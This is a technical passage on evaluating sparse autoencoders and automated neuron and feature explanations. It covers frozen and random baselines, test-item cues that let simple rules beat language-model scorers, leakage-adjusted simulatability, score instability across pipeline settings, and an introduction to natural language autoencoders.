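FVE is sometimes related to recovery. Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, at two sparsity levels each. Ranking the eight SAEs by FVE gives almost the same order as ranking them by how closely their directions match the true features. The absolute FVE values are still misleading, since a BatchTopK SAE with an FVE of 0.80 had an average best match of only 0.32 in cosine similarity.

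### Freezing parts of the SAE at random values

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. If a score measures whether an SAE has learned the right features, an SAE with random features should do much worse. They trained three baselines on the same 500 million tokens:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns to use them.
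- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- The frozen encoder keeps random weights, so only the decoder and the level at which each latent becomes active can adapt.

Besides FVE, the comparison uses three scores that researchers often cite as evidence of meaningful features. Sparse probing trains a classifier on only the one or five latents that best separate two kinds of text, and a score of 0.5 is chance. Causal editing copies some latent values from "Tokyo" into the code for "Paris". This should change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French, and the score averages success on the two. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict which passages activate it.

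The paper's summary gives these pairs of scores, with the baseline first: 0.79 and 0.85 on FVE, 0.87 and 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. Each baseline score comes from whichever baseline did best on that measure, so the pairs don't describe any single SAE. The table lists the baselines separately for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. "Matched" random directions follow the covariance of real activations, and "uniform" ones are equally likely to point in any direction.

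| SAE | FVE | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on FVE and equals it on causal editing. The strictly frozen decoder does neither, but it does best among the baselines on probing, where the matched version keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance with one latent. On interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scores 0.88 and the trained SAE 0.90. The frozen encoder does much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

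Causal editing also needs a baseline. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve the second fact without changing the first. The matched frozen decoder scores 0.054 above that baseline, only a quarter of the trained SAE's 0.220. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs score between 0.51 and 0.53. Shi and colleagues therefore treat layer 12 as the only informative comparison of the three.

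### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking results, and their interpretation depends on how much that decoder can learn. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it can hardly learn any features. In 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 random starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the SAE must work by combining directions that stay almost random.

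The calculation is about matching a feature almost exactly, but a direction can be useful with a looser match. Let s be the random start and t a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction 0.8s + 0.6t also has length 1, and it satisfies the constraint because its cosine with s is 0.8. Its cosine with t is 0.6, whereas the best match to t among 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore store a lot of information about typical activations.

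Korznikov and colleagues also varied the limit. The second column of the table follows from the same geometry.

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Highest cosine with a feature at right angles to the start | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 |
| 1 (strictly frozen, uniform) | 0 | 0.430 |

Letting each direction turn by up to 18 degrees (a cosine of at least 0.95) closes more than 60% of the FVE gap between the strictly frozen SAE and the fully trained one, so these small turns cannot be just noise around a random dictionary.

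A later experiment suggests that soft-frozen directions move as far as the constraint allows. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained SAEs from the same random start with and without the constraint. The median cosine between a direction and its starting point was 0.800 with the constraint, exactly at the limit, and 0.231 without it, so most unconstrained directions moved far from where they began. Korznikov and colleagues had chosen their limit partly because the directions in one of their SAEs had barely moved after 5% of training, when FVE had already reached 0.80 and would end at 0.86.

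Early reconstruction scores may be a poor guide to when the directions have settled. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between SAEs with different random starts kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Even fully trained SAEs can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them.

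#### Capacity as another explanation

The strictly frozen decoder is a better test of what random directions can do. Its dictionary contains nothing learned from activations except, in the matched version, their covariance, so it has almost no prior. Its FVE of 0.43 to 0.57 must come mainly from information in the code.

The code has plenty of room for that information. The number of ways to choose 160 active latents out of 73,728 is so large that the choice alone can carry

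log₂ C(73,728, 160) ≈ 1,640 bits

and the values of the active latents carry more. This is an upper limit, because some latents are active more often than others and many occur together. For comparison, if an activation were 2,304 independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance, an ideal code of 1,640 bits could reach an FVE of 1 − 2^(−2 × 1,640/2,304), or 0.63. Real activations need fewer bits for the same score, because much of their variance lies in a small number of directions.

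The same arithmetic helps to explain the synthetic test. The choice of which 20 of 3,200 latents are active carries about 172 bits to describe 100 numbers, which could in principle give an FVE of 0.91. An SAE with this much capacity can reconstruct well even if its directions are wrong.

Part of the baselines' performance therefore comes from ample capacity, not from a decoder that guesses well. Korznikov and colleagues similarly suggest that the encoder learns to select useful combinations from a large random dictionary, but they don't claim to have confirmed this. Their main conclusion holds either way, because a high FVE doesn't establish that an SAE has found the model's features. But the explanation affects which control to run. A prior-only baseline would not reveal the problem, because the code does contain the information. Reducing the number of active latents might, because a random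 dictionary should need more of them than a good one to reach the same FVE.

#### Replies and further tests

Shi and colleagues give the most direct published assessment of these baselines. They point out that the encoder, biases and thresholds are still trained when the decoder is frozen, so the baselines do not remove everything that training contributes. This matters especially for probing and interpretability, which depend only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and it is still trained in two of the three baselines.

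They also cite an earlier test by Makelov and colleagues in which a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained SAEs. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The experimenters changed only a few latents and checked whether the model then behaved as if it had read a different sentence. A large random dictionary has little room to compensate when only a few latents are edited, which may explain the difference in performance.

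Noël measured causal effects more directly, by switching off one latent at a time and recording how much the model's predictions changed for a given change in the activation. The effect was 2.1 times as large for a trained SAE as for an untrained one. It was 1.11 times as large as for soft-frozen SAEs with a limit of 0.8 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.27), and 1.36 times as large as for those with a limit of 0.9 (1.24 to 1.58). Noël concludes that most of the trained SAE's advantage over an untrained one comes from the encoder.

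Some of the scores are also too noisy to detect modest differences. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the SAEBench tests on a single SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. For probing with one latent, two single-run scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and the matched frozen decoder is 0.029, though Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise but does not remove it. In Chanin's tests, reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly than any other score, but it doesn't identify features.

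A dictionary can score well on sparse probing without SAE training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built one from the matrix that Gemma uses to turn its last activation into word predictions, without training on any activations. This dictionary kept 92–100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. It isn't random, though, because the matrix is a product of Gemma's training.

Learned directions do help on other tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matched corresponding items, such as mathematical statements or terms in different languages, by comparing their codes. A trained SAE did significantly better than a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons. The random dictionary did worse than the original activations on every task.

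### SAEs on transformers with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs normally on a language model with randomised weights. Such a model has learned nothing about language, so if SAEs score similarly on it and on a trained model, the scores do not show that an SAE has found something the trained model learned.

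They trained SAEs on several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the ordinary trained model. Another had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A third kept the trained word embeddings (the input vectors for each token) but randomised everything else, and a fourth was the model before its first training step. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each embedding, so even the same word had a different input vector each time.

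For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those of the noise control stayed near chance. FVE was also broadly similar for trained and random models, and often far lower for the control. In smaller models, the gap in interpretability between trained and random versions was wider. Loss recovered is no help in this comparison, because a random model predicts badly whether its activations are intact or not. (Heap and colleagues describe that score as the increase in loss with the SAE divided by the increase with zeros, which is the share lost, or one minus the usual score.)

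If each token has a consistent embedding, even a network with random weights turns different tokens into different activations, and an SAE can learn a latent for each common token. Such a latent is easy to describe, so it gets a high interpretability score. To test this explanation, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model, which suggests more abstract features, while most latents in the random models continued to respond to one token or a few. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* gives the same explanation and adds that SAEs on a trained model also find features that a random one would lack, such as a token's position in the text.

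These SAEs captured information about the input, so their reconstructions were not guesses, but it would be a mistake to attribute that information to the language model's training. The current token, like the topic in code A, may account for much of the variance without showing anything about what the model has computed from the context.

A test with a known answer separates trained and random models much better. Shi and colleagues describe such a test for SAEs trained on a transformer that predicts chess moves. The task was to reconstruct the positions of the pieces from the active latents. The best SAEs scored 0.85 on the trained model and 0.01 on a random one, while linear probes on the trained model's activations scored 0.98.

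Guessing could raise the score even on this test. In the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, the reconstruction still scored 0.52. Many pieces were on their starting squares, so a rule based on the usual position could place them correctly without information about the game. When the experimenters left those squares out, the score fell to 0.01.

### Controls to report

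A report on an SAE's fidelity should give the losses as well as the ratio. It should list the loss of the intact model and the loss after replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, with zeros, with their mean, and with a coarse code such as the average activation for each token. The coarse code can serve as a second zero point for FVE. The report should also name the component that the SAE reconstructs and the tokens at which the experimenter replaced its activations, so that readers can tell what information bypassed the SAE.

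For claims about features, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines with the same data and settings as the SAE and scoring them on every measure used to support the claim. They also recommend repeating the runs with several seeds and comparing the SAE with the baselines on each measure separately. Strictly frozen and soft-frozen results belong in separate rows, along with the final cosine similarity between each direction and its initial value. Repeating the comparison with fewer active latents also helps, because capacity is scarcer there. Tests of causal editing should include the score of an edit that does nothing.

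To show that an SAE reveals something the language model learned, the experimenter also needs an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model. The two may still have similar average scores because of single-token latents, so the comparison should include latents that respond to many different tokens, or facts available only from earlier text. For example, one could test whether the spliced model can still repeat an eight-digit reference number from the first paragraph of a letter to a bank.

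## Testing explanations scored by simulation

An explanation of an SAE latent describes when the latent is active, for example on French text or on mentions of a bank. Dictionaries contain far too many latents for people to describe by hand, so researchers have one language model write the explanations and another, the simulator, test them by predicting activations from them. This is a reconstruction test in which the explanation is the code and the simulator is the decoder. But the simulator has learned a great deal about language and also receives the test passages, so it may predict activations well even when the explanation contributes little.

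### Explain, simulate, correlate

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method to explain neurons, the individual units inside a language model. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and used the much larger GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages in which a neuron is highly active, along with its activation at each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
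2. GPT-4 receives the explanation and a set of test passages, without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and true activations over all tokens in all the test passages.

A score of 1 means the predictions match the true activations up to a change of scale, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

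In this test, the original is the list of true activations, the code is the explanation, and the simulator also receives the test passage. The passage determines the activation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, so the explanation only has to identify the neuron. A simulator that could compute GPT-2 XL's activations itself would need only the neuron's number. The score therefore measures how useful an explanation is to one particular simulator, much like the usable information defined by Xu and colleagues.

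Most neurons are rarely active, so random passages give the simulator little to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, calculated on both random passages and the passages that activate a neuron most. In its announcement, OpenAI said that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

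A high correlation doesn't show that the explanation captures what the neuron does in the model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a stricter test from the same paper, which inserts the simulated activations into the model and measures how much its predictions change:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the mean activation)

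This score has the same form as FVE, with the neuron's mean activation as the zero point. It takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later tested their explanations as claims about which texts activate a neuron and about the neuron's causal effects. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little causal support.

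### Detection and fuzzing

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the token-by-token prediction with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer reads an explanation and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the explanation. For a feature that responds to banks, the marked tokens might be "bank" in a letter of complaint, which fits, or "with" and "green" in a recipe, which do not.

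They estimated that scoring 100,000 features, with 100 passages per feature and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. They also had people rate 81 explanations. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

Another of their methods, surprisal scoring, has a null code built in. For a passage x and an explanation z, it computes

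log p(x|z) − log p(x|z̃)

where z̃ is a fixed, irrelevant explanation. This is the gain over prior for a single passage. The explanation scores well if the gain is usually larger for passages that activate the feature than for others. But the method's rank correlation with the human ratings was only 0.34, so subtracting a baseline does not by itself produce a good measure.

The choice of passages also affects the score. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but simulation scoring tends to favour such explanations. If the test passages rarely contain "stop" in other contexts, the simulator will make few of the mistakes that would show the explanation is too broad. Pairwise identification has the same weakness when the wrong candidate comes from a different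 category.

### How a poor explanation can earn a good score

Credit that the explanation has not earned can come from three sources:

- The simulator may already know enough to predict the answer.
- The way the experimenter built the test items may give the answer away.
- The explanation may state the answer without describing how the model arrived at it.

The high interpretability scores of SAEs with random directions, or on models with random weights, are a separate problem.

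### Cues in the test items

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested the second source by scoring public test sets with simple rules that use neither the explanation nor the words of the passage. The largest set came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their explanations and scores. Chen took 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 random features of an SAE on GPT-2 small. A run typically has 20 passages in which the feature is active (positives) and five in which it is not (negatives). Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt them. A fixed version of the scoring code produced the same marks for every item.

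#### The number of marks

In a positive, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in the passage. In a negative, it marks n random tokens, where n is the average number of active tokens in the positives, rounded up. Many active tokens fall below the 30% threshold, so negatives have an average of 3.6 marked tokens, while positives have 1.9.

Suppose the positives for a bank feature have three active tokens on average, but only one or two of them reach the threshold. Every negative then has three marks and most positives have fewer, so answering "no" whenever a passage has three marks will nearly always be right.

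On the Neuronpedia runs, this count rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that scored the same items. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, so chance is 0.5. The rule classified every negative correctly and misclassified only the roughly 6% of positives that happened to have n marks.

The rule requires n, which the code computes from the activations of the positives. Chen therefore also tried a rule that uses all the marks in a run, without labels, and outputs "yes" for any passage with fewer marks than the maximum. In a preregistered test on 500 further GPT-2 features, this rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs for the larger model Gemma-2-2B, its lead was inconclusive.

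How much any rule can learn from the marks depends on how differently they are distributed in the two groups:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the share of positives and the share of negatives that meet any one criterion. If 90% of positives but no negatives have fewer than n marks, and the marks of the remaining positives look like those of the negatives, TV is 0.9 and the best possible rule scores 0.95. If the marks have the same distribution in both groups, every rule that uses only marks scores 0.5.

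#### Centred windows and sequence order

Simulation sets have other cues, such as a token's position in the passage. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 passages are windows of 17 tokens cut around the highest activation, so 91.3% of the activating passages peak at the middle token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations across the 500 features.

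In the files OpenAI released with Bills et al., each neuron's five most activating sequences come first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five sequences and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227 on 400 sampled neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it could not have used it.

The table compares the rules with language models on the same items. The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies, and the simulation scores are correlations.

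| Test items | Rule that ignores the explanation | Rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small, 500 features | Count the marks, knowing n | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, 500 further features | Count the marks, not knowing n | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma-2-2B, 12 features | Count the marks, knowing n | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, centred windows, 49 features | Predict the middle token | 0.720 | 0.386 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
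| Simulation, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict the first five sequences | 0.227 | 0.160 (GPT-4) |

Newer code can still contain such cues. The current version of delphi, the library that Paulo and colleagues released, no longer centres its windows by default, but it marks the token at index 24 in every negative example. In Chen's reconstruction of delphi's test items, answering "yes" whenever that token was unmarked scored 0.978.

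### Credit within and between sequences

A simulation score pools tokens from many sequences, so it can be high even if the simulator can't tell which tokens in a sequence activate the feature. Chen separates the two kinds of success with an exact formula:

r = r_w √(1 − h²) √(1 − k²) + r_b h k

The overall correlation between true and predicted activations is r. The share of variance in the true activations that comes from differences between sequence averages is h², and k² is the same share for the predicted activations. The correlation between true and predicted sequence averages is r_b, and r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after each sequence's average is subtracted from its tokens' values.

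For example, suppose a simulator learns from an explanation that a feature has to do with banking, and predicts high activations throughout every passage about banks. Let h = 0.5, k = 0.8, r_b = 0.9 and r_w = 0.1. Then

- within sequences: 0.1 × √0.75 × √0.36 = 0.05
- between sequences: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

The score is 0.41, which looks respectable, but only 0.05 of it comes from distinguishing tokens within a passage.

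A simulator that gives every token in a sequence the same value can score at most h, here 0.5, and it reaches h if it predicts each sequence's true average. In the example with 64 topics, differences between topics account for 70% of the variance. Code A contains only the topic, so its correlation is √0.70, or about 0.84, and none of that correlation reflects individual detail.

On OpenAI's 400 neurons, h averages 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. Chen also ran Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197, and differences between sequences accounted for 0.027 of its 0.037 lead over GPT-4.

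An explanation that correctly names the topic of the activating passages deserves the credit it gets for predicting differences between sequences. But that credit does not support a claim about which words activate the feature.

### Whether the cues change the conclusions

A simple rule's high score shows that the items contain a cue, but not that the language models used it. Chen tested this by giving each negative the marks of a positive, so that the number and position of marks no longer revealed the answer. The count rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models that produced the stored results, scored 0.861 with the original marks, and its score changed by −0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.005 to 0.003) with the new ones. The mark cues therefore did not inflate this model's score.

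The evidence on other scorers is less clear. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted positives with an unmarked middle token 24 percentage points less often than other positives in the same run. It may have used the position of the marks, or those passages may have been harder to judge. Google has since retired the model, so Chen could not test it with the new marks. Neither Gemini nor Llama accepted positives less often when the positives had as many marks as the negatives.

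To remove the position cue, Chen cut windows of 64 tokens from web text so that the highest activation could fall anywhere. On these windows, predicting the middle token gave a correlation of 0.003. When given the real explanation, Jev reached a correlation of 0.331, compared with 0.013 when given a shuffled one from another feature. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from within sequences. Llama-3.1-8B also scored higher with the real explanation (0.194) than with a shuffled one (0.019), so both models used the explanations.

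Jev had scored higher, 0.478, on the centred windows. When Chen varied the length and centring of the windows separately, short windows raised the score by 0.084 and centring lowered it by 0.006, so centring doesn't explain the gap.

Published comparisons usually depend on which feature or dictionary scores higher, not on the scores themselves. Jev's rankings of 49 features on centred and natural windows had a rank correlation of 0.732, and a preregistered test did not show that centring distorted the ranking. Removing the mark cues changed the gap between two Gemma dictionaries by at most 0.015 in either direction, at 95% confidence. The published gap is 0.03, though Chen's rerun did not reproduce it even with the original marks.

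The results therefore do not show that published rankings are wrong, but the ranking test may not be sensitive. When Chen planted a cue in half of the features, the test detected no distortion in any of 200 attempts. The cue had raised the scores but hardly changed the order, so it is still unknown whether the test can detect a real reordering.

#### A simulator trained without explanations

A smaller experiment by Chen shows why the choice of null code matters here too. Chen trained a small text encoder to predict activations on Neuronpedia's centred windows from the passage and the explanation, and it scored 0.526 on features held out of training. A copy trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The original encoder kept only 12% of its score when given a blank explanation at test time, so that test alone would overstate how much the explanation contributes.

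The blank explanation was unlike anything in training, so the low score partly reflects unfamiliar input. The score with explanations was 0.088 higher than the retrained copy's. The copy may have learned the position cue, the kinds of words that tend to activate features, or both.

#### Chen's four checks

Chen recommends four checks for benchmarks of this kind:

- Report the best rule that ignores the explanation next to every score.
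- Cut windows at random positions, and include the marker that opens a text when recomputing activations. Without the marker, recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.082 with the stored ones, compared with 0.978 with it.
- Draw the marks for negatives from the same distribution as those for positives.
- Report the part of a simulation score that comes from within sequences.

Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it is higher than every such rule's score and a shuffled explanation's score is not.

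### Simulators that already know the task

Researchers also use simulators to test explanations of a model's outputs. The simulator reads an explanation of how a classifier works and predicts the classifier's answers on new texts. How well it predicts them is called simulatability. The simulator's own knowledge is a larger problem here, because the simulator can often solve the classifier's task without the explanation.

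Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using classifiers for film reviews, news, emotions and the professions of people in short biographies. They chose test texts so that the classifier labelled exactly half of them correctly. A simulator that always gave the correct label would therefore match the classifier 50% of the time.

With only a description of the task and the class names, the simulators matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. A simulator that matches all of the classifier's correct answers must also match 40% of the classifier's errors to reach 70%. Perhaps the simulator made the same mistakes on those texts, or the texts had doubtful labels.

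Poché and colleagues found that adding explanations helped only a little. They tried lists of concepts, importance scores for each word, and written reasons. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, concepts and word scores gave gains that were statistically significant but small compared with the variation between experiments. Results were similar with Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, but the pattern reversed with Llama-3.1-8B.

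The content of the explanations often made little difference to their scores. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept that supports "dentist", with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another gave only a concept that counts against "dentist", with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both methods averaged 0.712. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger, annoyance and neutral.

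Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly solve the task themselves, but note that the results don't prove the explanations went unused. The explanations may have contained little information the simulators didn't already have. The simulators had at most about 15 billion parameters and didn't use step-by-step reasoning, so current models may behave differently.

### Explanations that leak the answer

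An obvious remedy is to hide the class names. If the classifier's answers appear as "Class_0" and "Class_1", the simulator can't predict them just by recognising a surgeon's biography. It has to infer what the labels mean from the examples and explanations.

But hiding the class names rewards explanations for revealing them. Poché and colleagues added a baseline that explains each class by giving its name, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. This baseline doesn't describe how the classifier decides, but it scored higher than every real method once the class names were hidden. Removing the names from the explanations would not fully solve the problem, since "performs operations" reveals the same class.

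Hase, Zhang and colleagues had studied a more direct leak in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), in which a model's explanation of its answer reveals that answer. One of their questions asks what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, with "exhaustion" among the choices. The explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" reveals the model's choice even to someone who hasn't seen the question.

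Their score, LAS, corrects for both the simulator's knowledge and the leak. For each question, the gain is 1 if the simulator predicts the model's answer only with the explanation, −1 if it does so only without it, and 0 otherwise. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from it without the question. The score averages the gains in each group separately and gives both groups equal weight:

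LAS = ½ (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

In a hypothetical example, 90% of explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy from 85% to 97%. The other 10% do not leak and lower its accuracy from 80% to 60%. Overall accuracy with explanations is 93.3%, but LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so it is ½ (12 − 20), or −4 percentage points.

The table shows some of the results. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions like the one about runners.

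| Explanations from | Accuracy, SNLI | LAS, SNLI | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | LAS, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A model that explains without conditioning on its answer | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |
| A model that explains a given answer | 99.97% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |

On CommonsenseQA, the explanations in the last row led to higher accuracy than those written by people, but their LAS was close to zero. On SNLI, accuracy was 93.7% but LAS was strongly negative, mainly because explanations that did not leak tended to mislead the simulator.

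Leaking is not a fault in itself. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the human explanations for CommonsenseQA leak, as do about 97% of those for SNLI. The few nonleaking explanations carry half the weight in LAS, which can make it imprecise. When the researchers acted as the simulator, the rank correlation between their gains and the model simulator's was only 0.29. Crowd workers' ratings did not correlate well with LAS and were most closely related to whether an explanation leaked, so asking people which explanations they prefer does not remove the problem.

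LAS would also miss the leak that Poché and colleagues found. The explanation "Class_0 means surgeon" would not count as leaking, because the simulator cannot use it to predict the classifier's answer without reading the biography. The measured gain would still be large, because with the class names hidden, the simulator is at chance without an explanation. Detecting this leak requires a separate baseline in which the explanation only names the classes.

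### How pipeline settings move the scores

Even without cues or leaks, a score may depend on arbitrary choices in the pipeline. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed these choices one at a time for SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured whether features kept their relative scores with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

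The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes with the setting. An ICC of 1 means the setting has no effect, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The results for Pythia-160M were as follows.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of activating passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the explanations | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
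| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, though it should not affect them, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. For simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance. The effect of changing the source of the texts is harder to interpret, because a feature for computer code may really be easier to explain on code. But the scores were also inconsistent between two general collections of web text.

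Averages over many features hid much of this instability. Across four sources of text, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 while individual features moved up and down the ranking. Researchers choosing particular features for further study would therefore see more of the instability than those reporting averages.

Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, but here it was unreliable under every change, including a paraphrase of the explanation. The two studies used different models and SAEs, and agreement with people on average doesn't guarantee that one feature's score is repeatable. Rankings can be more stable than this. In Chen's test of 49 features, which kept the explanations the same, the rankings from two halves of the natural windows had a correlation of about 0.89.

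Repeatable scores can still be misleading. As Chen points out, a cue present in every setting adds no variance, so van der Ben and colleagues' design cannot detect it.

### Controls, in order

The cheapest controls come first, since a flaw in the test items affects everything after them.

1. Before running a simulator, score the items with rules that use only the number of marks, their positions, and the order of the sequences. If any rule does much better than chance, rebuild the items and test them again.
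2. Add negatives that nearly fit the explanation. For a feature described as "complaints to banks", these could be friendly letters to banks and complaints to shops.
3. Run the simulator with the real explanation, with one from an unrelated feature, and with one from a similar feature (a same-category shuffle).
4. Run the same simulator without an explanation and report the gain. If the simulator was trained for the task, train another copy without explanations.
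5. For explanations of a model's outputs, test a baseline that only names the answer or the class. Report the gain separately for explanations that leak and for those that do not, and include plenty of cases where the model is wrong.
6. Split simulation scores into the parts from within and between sequences, using the formula above.
7. Repeat the whole evaluation with several random draws before comparing features or dictionaries. van der Ben and colleagues advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the best features overlap less than twice as much as chance would produce. They also ask researchers to report the texts, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer.
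8. If the explanation claims that a feature causes something, change the feature's activation and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation predicts.

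## Testing written descriptions of a model's activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a language model's activation at a single token, whereas an explanation of a feature covers its behaviour across many texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. An NLA's reconstruction score is also its training signal, so any guess that raises the score will become more common in the descriptions.

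### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the target model, the language model under study.

- The verbalizer is the encoder. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token, and the activation h takes the place of that token's usual input vector. The verbalizer then writes a description z, which consists of four or five short passages.
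- The reconstructor is the decoder. It keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h.

Training minimizes the squared error of the round trip:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, and the average is over activations and the verbalizer's descriptions of them. The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so the score ignores magnitude. They train the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

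A copy of the target model writes nonsense when first used as the verbalizer, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets cut off at random points and listed the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write this list from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the list. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so the verbalizer starts out imitating Claude's guesses about what the activation contains.

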